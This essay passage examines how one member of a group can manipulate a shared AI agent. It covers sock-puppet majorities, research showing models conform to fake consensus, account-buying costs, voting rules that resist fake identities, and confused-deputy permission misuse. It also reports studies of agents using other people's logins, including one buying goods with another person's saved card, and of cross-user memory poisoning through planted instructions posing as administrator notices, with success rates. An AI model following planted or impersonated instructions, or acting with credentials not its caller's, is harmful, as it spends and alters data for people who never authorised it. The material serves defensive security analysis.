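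A member who runs sock puppets also writes their profiles, and so controls how the fake majority is described. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four models that one, three, five or nine others had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. Larger groups had more influence, but the description of the group mattered more. When nine "experts" were wrong about a reading passage, the models followed them 36.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% when the nine were described as other language models. Nine "friends" had about as much influence as the language models. On moral questions, the models followed wrong experts 63.9% of the time.

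An attacker can also build up an account's standing in advance. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that is closer to Dev's because it has no right answer. Each model took part in a 20-person meeting that voted on whether to display a banana or an apple, and the prompt told it which fruit it preferred. When also shown a record of past meetings in which others had backed a certain speaker, four of six models voted with that speaker more often. So a few sock puppets that spend a month agreeing with Dev about trivial things might make him more persuasive when the trip comes up, even if they never vote.

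*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) reports the result that most undermines informal majorities. Hu and Qu asked six small open-weight models a question, inserted six lines asserting a wrong answer, and asked again. The models abandoned 57.4% of their correct answers when the lines came from numbered people, 66.5% when the lines had no speaker, and 10.3% when they were only asked to double-check. In a further test on two of the models, one line repeated six times changed 74.7% of correct answers, while six differently named speakers changed 62.7%. In these models, at least, the effect did not depend on how many people appeared to agree.

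In nearly all these experiments, the model is a participant with its own answer, and following the others is a mistake. A group agent under majority rule is supposed to follow the others, so training it to resist them would not fix the problem. It needs to count people rather than the amount of agreeing text. As with ranks, ordinary code can do this if every vote is a recorded entry from a listed account. Dev then gains nothing from labels, repetition or a friendly history, and needs real votes from listed accounts.

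### What an extra account costs

Many platforms open an account only after the applicant enters a code sent by text message. Vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell these codes, and the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives their prices for the year to July 2025. A code cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID. The average was $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram. Discord, which hosts many community servers, was among the platforms with the most codes for sale.

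Some codes fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large vendor and over 90% with another. If each attempt costs $c$ and a share $s$ of them succeed, reversing a lead of $d$ votes costs about

$$\frac{(d+1)\,c}{s}$$

Dev's two accounts would cost him just under ten dollars at the WhatsApp price and the lower success rate, even if he paid for every failed attempt. That is a small price for deciding the group's trip. A phone check deters impulsive people and makes thousands of accounts expensive, but one or two extra accounts are enough to swing most votes in a small group.

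Getting the accounts into the group is often harder. An open community server admits anyone who has the link, and nobody is likely to notice two more strangers among 2,000 members. In Ana's five-person channel, two new members who both favor Oslo would raise questions. A company directory is even harder to get into, because the employer creates each account for someone on its payroll. Dev would have to deceive the personnel department or take over a colleague's login. The directory is weakest where accounts don't correspond to one employee, such as shared mailboxes and contractors' guest accounts.

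One member can also fake a majority by using several AI assistants. Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, describes a forum for AI agents where about 17,000 people owned 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of about 88 each. If assistants are allowed to post in a channel, a fair count has to link each one to the person who runs it. The count can still be wrong if an attacker takes over another member's assistant. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this as a form of Sybil attack, in which one agent gains many voices by compromising other agents rather than creating fake ones.

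There seems to be no documented case of sock puppets capturing a deployed group agent. The false majority in Project Vend didn't involve extra accounts, and Moltbook, which did involve them, had no shared agent to capture. This is only weakly reassuring, because group agents are new and a successful attack would look like an ordinary vote.

### Proving that each account is a person

A stronger check is to require proof that each account belongs to a different person. The simplest proof is an identity document, which works but tells the group's administrator who everyone is. That may be acceptable at work, where colleagues already know each other's names, but it is a serious problem in a support group for an illness or a server whose members live under a hostile government.

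Proof-of-personhood credentials are designed to avoid this. An issuer checks once that an applicant is a real person who has not applied before, perhaps by examining a passport or scanning an iris, and gives that person a digital credential. To join a server, the holder proves cryptographically that he has a valid credential without revealing which one. The proof also produces a code that is always the same for that person on that server but different on every other server. If Dev tries to join twice, the server receives the same code twice and rejects him, but the proof doesn't reveal his name or allow the server to track him on other sites.

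The privacy risk moves to the issuer, who has to handle passports or biometric data and keep enough information to recognise a second application. A leak there could do more harm than a leak of phone numbers, because people cannot replace their irises. People without papers, or who reasonably distrust the issuer, may lose their vote. One person may still be able to join three times if a server accepts credentials from three issuers, and people can sell or lend their credentials. This system is far too elaborate for a vote on a team trip, but makes more sense for a large pseudonymous community whose agent controls real money.

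### When the accounts belong to real people

Identity checks can't stop real people from coordinating their votes. If Dev recruits two friends to a community server and they vote for Oslo with him, all three would pass even a perfect identity check, because each is a real person with their own phone number, passport and iris, and each votes once.

The agent can't reliably detect the arrangement from behaviour either. Accounts that vote alike and post at similar times may be following a secret plan, or they may belong to people who want the same thing and read the same message. Ana, Ben and Chloe also vote alike. A filter that discounted similar votes would reduce the influence of every group with a common interest, and looking for hidden agreements directly would mean reading private messages.

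It is debatable whether the group should object to a private agreement between Dev and Eli. One view is that the agreement is harmless, because each still votes as he chooses. Asking friends to turn up and vote is how people win elections, and members have no general duty to disclose whom they have talked to. The case against secrecy is that the other members can't respond to a campaign they don't know about, and may mistake five people repeating one person's argument for five independent judgements. That objection is stronger when the group is pooling opinions about a fact, such as which hotel is safer, than when it is adding up preferences. Payment and threats are worse than secrecy, because the vote then no longer reflects which outcome the voter wants.

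Dev could also recruit friends to vote, even though they may never go on the trip. A group can deal with this by fixing the list of voters before anyone announces the question, or by giving a vote only to people the decision affects. Neither rule stops Dev from getting Chloe to vote for Oslo by promising to cover her weekend shift.

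## Can a voting rule resist fake accounts?

Identity checks are meant to keep Dev's extra accounts out of the vote. A team could instead let those accounts vote but choose a rule under which they don't help him. Economists and computer scientists call a voting rule false-name-proof if no voter can gain by casting extra votes under other names, whatever the other voters do.

Wagman and Conitzer (2008) note in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* that simple majority fails this test. Dev's two extra accounts turn Oslo's defeat into a win. The lottery fails too, although nobody can manipulate it when the list of members is fixed. Oslo's supporters start with two of the five tickets, a 40% chance, and Dev's extra accounts raise that to four of seven, or 57%.

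False-name-proofness, the property of resisting fake accounts, has a weak and a strong version. *False-name-proof and strategy-proof voting rules under separable preferences* (Fioravanti and Massó, 2024) uses the weak version, which requires that a voter cannot gain by repeating his own ballot. The strong version also covers extra accounts that vote differently from their owner. Even the weak version rules out most familiar voting rules.

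### Why the number of supporters can't matter

Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, combine the weak version with participation, the requirement that nobody ever does better by not voting. A short argument in their proof explains most of the results in this area.

Suppose Dev opens a second account that copies his ballot. If the voting rule is false-name-proof, Dev can't gain from the copy. If the rule also satisfies participation, a real voter with Dev's tastes would lose nothing by joining, so the copy can't make the result worse for Dev either. If Dev is never indifferent between two different results, the copy therefore doesn't change the result.

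The outcome can therefore depend only on which opinions are present, not on how many people hold them. A three-to-two vote for Lisbon and a three-to-two vote for Oslo contain the same two opinions, so the rule must give both the same result. Unless it uses chance, it must then favour one trip in advance. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove more generally that when voters may rank the options in any order, no rule that avoids chance can satisfy both requirements and also be neutral, meaning that it treats all the options alike.

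A rule that uses chance can stay neutral, but the votes then have little influence on the result. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) describes every such rule that ignores voters' names, treats the options alike, satisfies participation and is false-name-proof in the strong sense. They all have the same form. With some fixed probability, the rule ignores the votes and picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and picks the one that all the voters prefer, or flips a coin if they disagree.

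With two options, the most responsive of these rules follows a unanimous vote and otherwise flips a coin. Wagman and Conitzer point out that it would flip the coin even if the vote were 100 to 1. In Ana's team, Oslo would win half the time even without fake accounts. Dev has no reason to cheat because the rule already gives the minority the same chance of winning as the majority.

The rule performs worse as the number of options grows. Suppose all five members rank Lisbon first out of $m$ destinations. The rule can choose Lisbon only if Lisbon is in the pair it draws, which happens with probability $2/m$. With three destinations, the team would get Lisbon two times out of three, even though every member prefers it.

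### Rules where one vote settles the matter

In Conitzer's result, acting and doing nothing have equal standing. Groups often don't see them as equal, and Fioravanti and Massó found usable rules in a setting where a rule can favour one over the other.

In their setting, a group chooses any subset of a list of items. Ana's team might be deciding which jobs its agent may do without asking: send a weekly summary, share the calendar with clients, pay invoices. Each member votes for the items he or she wants. Fioravanti and Massó assume that preferences are separable, which means that whether a member wants an item doesn't depend on which other items pass. They also require that no voter gains by misreporting his wishes (the rule is strategy-proof), that every subset is a possible result (the rule is onto), and that the rule is false-name-proof for groups of every size. Only quota rules meet all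 these conditions. With $n$ voters, an item $x$ passes exactly when

$$\big|\{\, i : i \text{ votes for } x \,\}\big| \ge q_x, \qquad q_x = 1 \ \text{ or } \ q_x = n$$

An item must keep the same kind of quota whatever the size of the group. If the rule must also treat all items alike, either every item has quota one or every item has full quota.

The only quotas safe from fake accounts are those where one supporter can already trigger the action or one objector can already block it, because extra accounts then add nothing to a power each member has. If an action needs two votes, or blocking it takes two objections, one member can supply both by opening a second account. For example, under an "everyone but one" rule in a team of five, four votes are enough to pass an action over Eli's single objection. If Eli opens a second account and objects from both, the action has four votes out of six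 but needs five, so he blocks it.

The quotas can differ between items. The team could require one vote to look up a timetable and everyone's approval to pay an invoice, and nobody could gain from using fake accounts on either. But large groups are hardly ever unanimous, so Fioravanti and Massó themselves call the rules the theorem allows "not appealing and reasonable", especially with many voters. On a server with 2,000 members, one person who dislikes the treasurer could block every payment without using any fake accounts.

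The rules also depend on separable preferences. Bonifacio and Fioravanti give the example of a hiring committee member who would love to employ either of two professors but expects chaos if both come. If voters can hold even one non-separable preference in addition to the separable ones, no rule can be false-name-proof, onto and neutral between items while also satisfying participation and using only each voter's favourite subset. The choice between Lisbon and Oslo has the same problem, since the budget covers one trip and nobody wants the agent to try to book both.

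### When extra accounts cost something

The theorems so far assume that an extra vote is free. Wagman and Conitzer asked what changes if each voter's first vote is free and every further vote costs $c$, measured as a share of what winning is worth to that voter. For two options A and B with $x_A \ge x_B > 0$ votes, the rule that stays closest to majority while remaining false-name-proof chooses A with probability

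$$P_A = \min\Big\{1,\ \tfrac12 + c\,(x_A - x_B)\Big\}$$

An option with unanimous support always wins. Each further vote a voter casts raises his chance of winning by at most $c$ and costs him $c$, so it never brings him a net gain. If $c$ is 0.15, Lisbon's three-to-two lead gives it a 65% chance of winning. Dev's two extra accounts would raise Oslo's chance from 35% to 65%, a gain of 0.30, but they would also cost him 0.30.

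The rule flips a weighted coin only when the lead is smaller than $1/(2c)$ votes. In a large group with independent opinions, such close results are rare, and Wagman and Conitzer prove that the chance of choosing the true majority winner approaches 1 as the group grows.

This rule doesn't help a small team much. At the prices in the previous section, an account might cost Dev about five dollars. If going to Oslo is worth 500 dollars to him, $c$ is 0.01, so Lisbon's one-vote lead gives it a 51% chance of being chosen, and only a lead of 50 votes would make it certain. A big server can have leads of that size. But if its agent controls a fund that an attacker values at 50,000 dollars, $c$ falls to 0.0001 and the lead would have to be 5,000 votes, more than the server has members.

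The rule also fails when supporters share the cost. With $c$ at 0.15, one extra account would tie the vote and raise Oslo's chance by 0.15. Dev would only break even by paying alone, but if he and Eli each pay half, each gains 0.15 for 0.075. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that also resists such coalitions, and it gives Lisbon only a 57.5% chance. Even in very large groups, this rule picks the less popular option at least 40% of the time if $c$ is 0.1 and each voter favours a given option with a probability between one third and two thirds.

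Charging for accounts protects a vote only if the rule also limits what each vote can do. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) gives an example that works like the lottery. A prize of 10 goes to an identity chosen at random, other people hold three identities, and each identity costs 0.1. A player with one identity expects to gain 2.4, and a player with two expects to gain 3.8. By the same formula, a player would do best with fourteen.

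Checking some accounts can have the same effect as charging for accounts. *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* (Conitzer, 2007) shows that it can be enough to check whether certain sets of ballots come from different people and discard some of those ballots if they don't.

### Giving the status quo a head start

Most groups can't accept unanimity or coin flips, so they need a more modest goal than making fake accounts worthless. *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) proposes two goals. Safety means that fake accounts can't force a change that most real members oppose. Liveness means that real members can still make a change when the fake accounts oppose it. A rule that never changes anything is perfectly safe, so safety is only useful together with liveness.

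Their defence is to require more than a simple majority to change the status quo. Let $s$ be the share of voting accounts that are fake, and suppose that everyone votes. In the worst case for safety, all the fakes vote for the change. The change should pass only if more than half of the real members, who are a share $1-s$ of the accounts, also want it. The threshold is therefore

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = \frac12 + \frac{s}{2}$$

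and a change needs more than this share of all votes. No lower threshold would be safe, because the fakes and slightly less than half of the real members could then reach it together.

In the worst case for liveness, all the fakes vote against the change, and the most that real members can do is vote for it unanimously. They succeed only if

$$1 - s > \frac12 + \frac{s}{2} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s < \frac13$$

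In other words, there must be fewer than half as many fakes as real members. Once the fakes make up a third of the accounts, they can veto every change. Shahaf and colleagues note that the same one-third limit appears in distributed computing, where machines must agree even though some may behave arbitrarily.

The table applies the rule to Ana's team of five, whose real members vote alongside a growing number of fakes.

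| Fake accounts | Accounts in total | Votes needed for a change | Real members needed if every fake votes no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 of 5 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 of 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | impossible |

With two fakes, the threshold is $9/14$ of seven votes, or 4.5, so a trip needs five. Oslo has only four, from Dev, Eli and the two fakes, so Dev can't force the booking. The five real members could still book a trip that all of them wanted. With three fakes, the threshold is $11/16$ of eight votes, or 5.5, so a trip needs six, and the five real members can't book one on their own even if they all agree.

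But Lisbon also loses. Its honest majority of three is short of the required five votes, so the agent books nothing. This rule is not false-name-proof, because Dev can still benefit from his extra accounts. They can't send the team to Oslo, but they keep it from going to Lisbon, which is the result he wants if he would rather stay at home.

Larger groups pay less, provided that fakes are a small share of their voters. If every fake opposes a change, the share of real members who must support it is

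$$\frac12 + \frac{s}{1-s}$$

With 5% fakes, this is about 55%, and with 10% it is about 61%. Shahaf and colleagues consider such a requirement quite reasonable.

Shahaf and colleagues suggest estimating $s$ by checking a random sample of voters and adding a margin of safety. If the owner of a server's agent checks 200 voters and finds ten fakes, the estimate is 5%. A margin of three points would raise it to 8% and put the threshold at 54% of all votes. An estimate that is too low makes the vote unsafe, and one that is too high needlessly blocks changes. An attacker can also open more accounts after the owner takes the sample, so the voter list should close before sampling begins.

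### What has to be on the ballot

The status quo can protect a group only if members can vote for it. Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, argue that it should be an option in every vote, even when a group is picking a restaurant. Otherwise, whoever draws up the list has already decided that something must change. In an election they cite, the leading proposal has four of the nine first-place votes, but the other five voters would all rather keep things as they are. If an agent asks "Lisbon or Oslo?" without offering "neither", the higher threshold cannot protect the status quo.

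The result of doing nothing also matters. If the team's hotel booking becomes non-refundable on Friday, keeping the status quo means spending the money. Dev could then get his way by blocking the cancellation instead of winning a vote.

Choosing a number requires a different version of the defence. Suppose the team's agent has a limit of 150 dollars a night for hotels, and the members propose 140, 150, 160, 170 and 180. A natural rule is to take the median, 160, but Fioravanti and Massó cite earlier work showing that the median isn't false-name-proof. If Dev, who proposed 180, opens two more accounts that propose the same, the median rises to 170.

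*Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule that adds imaginary votes for the status quo, a remedy that works for numbers as well as for yes-or-no votes. When everyone votes, one imaginary vote for each fake is enough. Two imaginary votes for 150 bring the median back to 160. In a vote on a single proposal, the imaginary votes have the same effect as the higher threshold.

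### When most members stay silent

This assumes that every real member votes, which rarely happens in a group chat. Meir and colleagues give an example with five accounts. Three belong to real people who all want to keep things as they are, and two are fake. If only one of the real people votes, the fake accounts win by two to one.

Let $m$ be the share of all accounts that belong to real members who stay silent. If nobody knows what they think, a safe rule has to allow for the possibility that all of them oppose the change. Support from more than half of the real members then still means more than $1/2 + s/2$ of all accounts, including those that didn't vote. The real members who do vote are a share $1-s-m$, so even a unanimous vote among them is enough only if

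$$1 - s - m > \frac12 + \frac{s}{2} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 3s + 2m < 1$$

Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule can do better. When the condition fails, a group has to give up either safety or liveness. Even with no fake accounts, more than half the members must vote.

With just two fake accounts in Ana's team, a change needs the votes of all five real members, so the agent can do nothing if Chloe is on a flight. With one fake account, a change needs four votes, so one member can be absent.

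A large server fails this condition almost every time. If 40 of its 2,000 accounts vote, about 98% are silent. Meir and colleagues show that the outlook improves if the real members who vote are a random sample of all real members. The condition then becomes

$$3s + m < 1$$

which means that fakes must make up less than a third of the accounts that actually vote. With 40 votes, the server could cope with 13 fakes.

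But people who answer a message in a group chat are seldom a random sample, because they are the ones who are awake, online and interested in the question. An attacker can bias the sample further by raising a question when opponents are likely to be away, so a vote that stays open for several days is safer than one that closes within the hour.

Meir and colleagues also suggest delegation, where each silent member's vote goes to the active voter whose views are closest. They find that this works very well with their rule, even when few real members vote, as long as those who do are a random selection. A chat could approximate it by letting members name a delegate in advance. For example, Ben might tell the agent to count him with Ana whenever he doesn't answer.

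Some groups do the opposite and count silence as consent. "I'll book Lisbon tonight unless someone objects" still requires every member's agreement, but treats silence as a yes. Extra accounts still don't help an attacker get the booking through, because one objection stops it. However, a member who is asleep loses her veto, and an attacker can exploit that without fake accounts.

### Strategic votes from real members

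A rule that handles fake accounts can still give real members a reason to vote against their true wishes. Majority rule avoids this problem when there are two options, since a member who prefers Oslo can never help Oslo win by voting for Lisbon, but the problem can arise when there are three or more.

Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give an example with three voters and options a, b and c. The option with the most first-place votes wins, and alphabetical order breaks ties. Voter 1 backs a, and voter 2 backs b. Voter 3 prefers c to b and b to a. If she votes honestly, all three options tie and a, her least favorite, wins. If she votes for b instead, b wins by two votes to one.

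Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies to every deterministic voting rule where at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order. It shows that if no voter can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, the outcome depends on only one person's preferences. Ana's team could therefore use an owner-only rule, which gives nobody a reason to lie, or a rule that counts several people's preferences, under which someone can sometimes gain by lying.

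A strategic vote raises the same doubt about capture as Chloe's traded vote. It can also backfire on the voter. In *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) describe a voter who abandons her favourite because she thinks it can't win. They warn that strategic reports can produce the wrong outcome, and the voter may have misjudged her favourite's chances.

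Quota rules are strategy-proof when preferences are separable, but not in general. Suppose the team votes separately on a flight and a train ticket, and Ana wants only one, preferably the flight. If she expects the train to pass, she should vote against the flight. If she is wrong about the train, she may end up with neither. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) studies how much a voter must know about the others before she can try this safely. An agent that posts a running tally gives her some of that information.

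Payments can remove the reason to lie. In a VCG mechanism, named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, each member states what an outcome is worth to her and pays for any loss her statement causes the others. Suppose Oslo is worth 150 dollars to Dev and 100 to Eli, while Lisbon is worth 100 to each of the other three members. If everyone is honest, Lisbon wins by 300 to 250. Dev could make Oslo win by claiming it is worth 400 to him, but he would have to pay the 200 dollars the others lose, which is more than the 150 Oslo is worth to him.

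Fake accounts undo this. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna name VCG as a well-known example of a mechanism that fails when extra identities are free. If Dev opens one more account and both of his accounts claim 400, Oslo would still win if either one were removed. Neither account changes the result on its own, so Dev pays nothing.

The same theorems come up in research on AI systems with several users. In an assistance game, an AI system tries to help a person whose preferences it has to learn. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a version in which one agent assists $N$ people who may want very different things. An earlier 2020 paper with the same main title points out that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to the most general case of these games. People therefore have a reason to mislead an agent that learns what they want before it acts,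 just as voters have a reason to misreport their preferences on a ballot.

Fickinger and colleagues found an exception for games they call collegial, where people earn a large enough part of the rewards through their own actions. The agent learns their preferences by watching them work, and nobody gains by pretending, because they would have to do the wrong work. No single person dictates the result, and the method works with more than two options. Dev might misstate his views on Oslo in a chat, but he is less likely to spend three evenings planning a trip he doesn't want. The exception suits teams that share the work with their agent better than teams that hand over the whole job, because an agent that does all the planning and booking has little of its members' work to learn from.

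## What does a member gain by being the one who calls the agent?

A voting rule protects Ana's team only if the agent holds a vote before it acts, but most group agents start work as soon as one member calls them. That member chooses when the agent starts and describes the task. He may also be able to use permissions he doesn't have himself. Even a member who can't call the agent may be able to leave an instruction that takes effect when someone else calls it.

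### Who can call the agent

The table shows the default settings of three products. OpenClaw's *Groups* gives the same rules for Slack, Microsoft Teams, Discord, WhatsApp and other chat services. Claude Tag is Anthropic's version of Claude for Slack channels. OpenAI described the ChatGPT settings when it launched group chats. These chats hold up to 20 added people and admit anyone who has the link, according to Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025).

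| Agent | Who can call it | What it does with other messages | What it acts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | People on an approved list, by mentioning it | Keeps them as background | Its owner's connections, minus any tools the owner withholds from the caller |
| Claude Tag | Anyone in the channel | Reads them and may reply | Its own accounts, with the same access for every caller |
| ChatGPT group chats | Anyone in the chat | Reads them and may reply | The models and usage allowance of the person it is answering |

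Owners can restrict who calls an agent and when it replies. OpenClaw can be set to accept calls only from its owner, and Claude Tag can require callers to belong to the company's Claude organisation or, on the Enterprise plan, to hold a certain role. Make Tech Easier describes a setting that makes ChatGPT reply only when someone mentions it. The creator of a company's own ChatGPT agent for Slack can choose whether it answers follow-up messages after the first mention.

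An agent can sometimes read what a member writes even if he isn't allowed to call it. By default, OpenClaw gives the model quoted and earlier messages from people who are not on the approved list. According to an earlier Anthropic guide, *Restrict where Claude Tag operates*, Claude could not see the text of a restricted member's replies in a thread. Claude now receives those replies with a label showing that the sender can't use it, and it may treat them as context but not as requests. It misses fewer useful facts, but the restriction now depends on the model following the label.

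### Choosing the moment and the place

Suppose anyone in Ana's channel can call the agent. Eli calls it at eleven at night, when the others are asleep, and says, perhaps truthfully, that the cheap fares to Oslo end at midnight. If the agent applies majority rule properly, he gains nothing, because Oslo still has only two votes. He gains if the agent treats the people who are online as the whole team, or treats the deadline as a reason to book before asking the others.

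Eli can also choose where to ask. OpenClaw keeps a separate session for each group by default, so an agent that has read three requests for Lisbon in one channel may have no record of them in another. Claude Tag doesn't carry what it learns in a private channel into the rest of the workspace. These boundaries protect privacy, but they also let Eli raise the trip where nobody has objected yet.

Nobody seems to have measured how often such timing works. A team can protect itself by keeping votes open longer and by deciding in advance where the agent looks for votes.

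A frequent caller may also be able to shut the others out by using up a shared spending limit. Anthropic's limits apply to a channel or a whole organisation, and according to its earlier guide, no setting capped what one member could spend in a channel. Claude declines work that would exceed the limit. If Eli uses up the channel's allowance after booking Oslo, Ana can't ask the agent there to cancel. In a ChatGPT group chat, he would use up only his own allowance, because each reply counts against the person ChatGPT is answering.

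### Borrowing the agent's permissions

A confused deputy is a program that has permissions from one party and misuses them on behalf of another. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a nearly true story about a compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler used its own permission and overwrote it.

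Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the user's, and no way to keep them apart. His solution was to replace file names with "capabilities", references that identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user could then have passed the compiler only files he was allowed to write to.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a definition for AI agents. Let $R$ be the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it opens a resource for a user although

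$$(s_{\text{user}}, s_{\text{target}}) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (s_{\text{agent}}, s_{\text{target}}) \in R$$

By this definition, Ana's agent is a confused deputy if it pays for Oslo at Eli's request when Eli has no right to spend from the travel budget.

Claude Tag deliberately allows some of this. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains that a member without access to a code repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel's profile gives Claude access. Anthropic argues that no single person's permissions are right for the whole of a task that several people steer, and that agents now keep working after the person who asked has logged off. Because Claude has its own accounts, members also can't use a shared channel to get into someone's private documents.

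The drawback is that every member can use whatever access the channel has. Anthropic says administrators can limit the channel to what its least-privileged member should have. This works for shared documents but not for the travel budget, because if Eli is in the channel and isn't allowed to spend money, the agent can't pay for anyone. It also becomes harder to trace who is responsible. On GitHub, Claude's code changes appear under the Claude GitHub App's name, and a reader has to follow a link to the Slack thread to see who asked for them.

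The same risk exists in OpenClaw, where everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority its owner gave it. OpenClaw does not support sharing one agent among people who don't trust each other. An owner can still block particular senders from using particular tools. The block still applies when the agent passes the work to a helper or queues it, so Eli can't get around it by asking the agent to delegate.

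Anthropic plans to add a check on the person asking. Claude would then act only within

$$P_{\text{channel}} \cap P_{\text{requester}}$$

the permissions that both the channel and the requester have. Fan and colleagues already put a similar check into code for protected information. Their program gives the model each member's authorisation as a settled fact, so the model only has to plan a polite refusal.

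Such a check would stop Eli from spending, but Dev could still book Oslo against the majority's wishes if he has the right to use the budget.

### Using another member's login

An agent can become a confused deputy without anyone trying to trick it. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents with a shared memory in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps with 99 users. The memory contained 763 logins from past sessions. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the five notes retrieved for the agent included someone else's login.

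The agents rarely used those logins. DeepSeek's model did so in at most three of 60 runs, depending on how the notes were written, and Claude Sonnet 5 in none of 30. In a deliberately difficult test, So and colleagues then replaced the requester's login for one app with another person's valid login and presented it as the requester's own record. All seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol, used it in 28 to 33 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15. In one run with a slightly different note, which did name the account's owner, DeepSeek's model bought earbuds with the other person's saved card and passed all nine of the task's automatic checks.

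These rates don't show how often this happens in practice. When the researchers put the requester's own login next to the other one, misuse fell from 31 runs to one for DeepSeek and to none for Claude Sonnet 5. The result is more useful as a guide to writing notes. When notes were otherwise identical, naming the login's owner in the sentence cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. However, with notes of this kind, each model completed three to five fewer tasks when the memory contained no wrong logins.

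### Planting an instruction for someone else to trigger

A member can also benefit when somebody else calls the agent. Suppose Eli tells the agent on Monday that all bookings for the team's trip should be for Oslo, and the agent saves this as a standing instruction. When Ana asks it to book the trip on Thursday, it follows Eli's instruction, and the team goes to Oslo unless she notices the destination in the confirmation.

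This attack is stronger when the agent uses the caller's permissions, because Ana is allowed to spend and Eli isn't. A check on the requester passes, since Ana really is the requester. OpenClaw chooses an agent's tools based on who made the current request, even when the model is also reading other people's messages.

Some products let ordinary members leave such instructions openly. According to Anthropic's earlier guide, any channel member could write to Claude's memory for that channel, create scheduled jobs and, unless an administrator prevented it, set the channel's instructions. If a company lets Claude answer guests or another company's staff, those people can also have it change the channel's notes. An attacker can do less in ChatGPT's group chats. PhoneArena reported that ChatGPT doesn't use personal memories in a group chat or create new ones from it, although a group can have its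 own custom instructions.

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *MURMUR*, gave the attack a name, cross-user poisoning, and tested it systematically. The researchers, from Princeton University and the company Sentient, assume an attacker with no special access. He can send a limited number of ordinary messages to the agent, each of which gets a normal reply, and he can't edit or delete the history. He succeeds if the agent later carries out his chosen actions while serving an honest user. In symbols, there must be an honest user $u$ and a later turn $t'$, in which the agent serves $u$, such that

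$$S_{\text{mal}} \preceq \Pi_A(W_{t'})$$

Here $W_{t'}$ is the record of the agent's tool use in that turn, $\Pi_A$ extracts the sequence of actions from it, and $\preceq$ means that this sequence matches the attacker's plan $S_{\text{mal}}$. A rude or misleading reply doesn't count unless the agent also acts.

The tests cover three simulated environments. Workspace has 40 tasks with email, calendars and files, and Slack has 21 tasks in a team chat. Both come from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. Airline has 50 customer-service tasks from Tau-Bench. The researchers divided these tasks between people, so one passenger might want to ask about a booking while her companion has the reservation number. Combining each task with each of its environment's three to six attacks gives 495 test cases. A language model wrote the honest users' messages. Each simulated user saw only the messages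 about their own task, but the agent saw all the messages.

The table shows the attack's success rate in per cent. For comparison, the last column gives the rate for ordinary prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a document. Those figures are available only for Workspace and Slack.

| Model | Workspace | Slack | Airline | Average | Average with input filter | Ordinary injection (Workspace, Slack) |
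|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.5 | 95.2 | 80.0 | 84.9 | 56.3 | 0.0, 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.0 | 81.9 | 81.3 | 69.4 | 43.3 | 0.0, 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.5 | 46.7 | 68.7 | 51.0 | 30.7 | 0.4, 3.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 6.2 | 3.0 | 47.3 | 18.8 | 6.8 | 1.7, 1.9 |

Ordinary injection succeeded less than 4% of the time with every model. Patlan and colleagues attribute the gap to training, in which developers teach models to treat text in a document as data and a user's message as an instruction. A member's message counts as an instruction, and the models they tested give every member the same user role.

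The gap probably has a second cause. The researchers gave both kinds of attack the same goals in Workspace and Slack, but they wrapped the cross-user versions in a different template, which imitated a notice from an administrator. The high rates therefore measure the combined effect of planting and impersonation. If Eli proposed a rule under his own name, the agent might accept it more or less often.

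The input filter, made by the company ProtectAI, flags messages that look like attacks. After the researchers removed the flagged messages, roughly two thirds of the successful attacks on the two strongest models remained. A stricter filter that flagged every instruction would stop the agent from doing its job, because group members give it instructions all day.

### How long a planted instruction lasts

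Patlan and colleagues also ran sessions in which one attack came before five honest tasks. Their results for the three environments add up to 103 sessions per model.

| Model | At least one task affected | At least four affected | All five affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 103 | 87 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72 | 44 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 69 | 20 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 35 | 8 | 7 |

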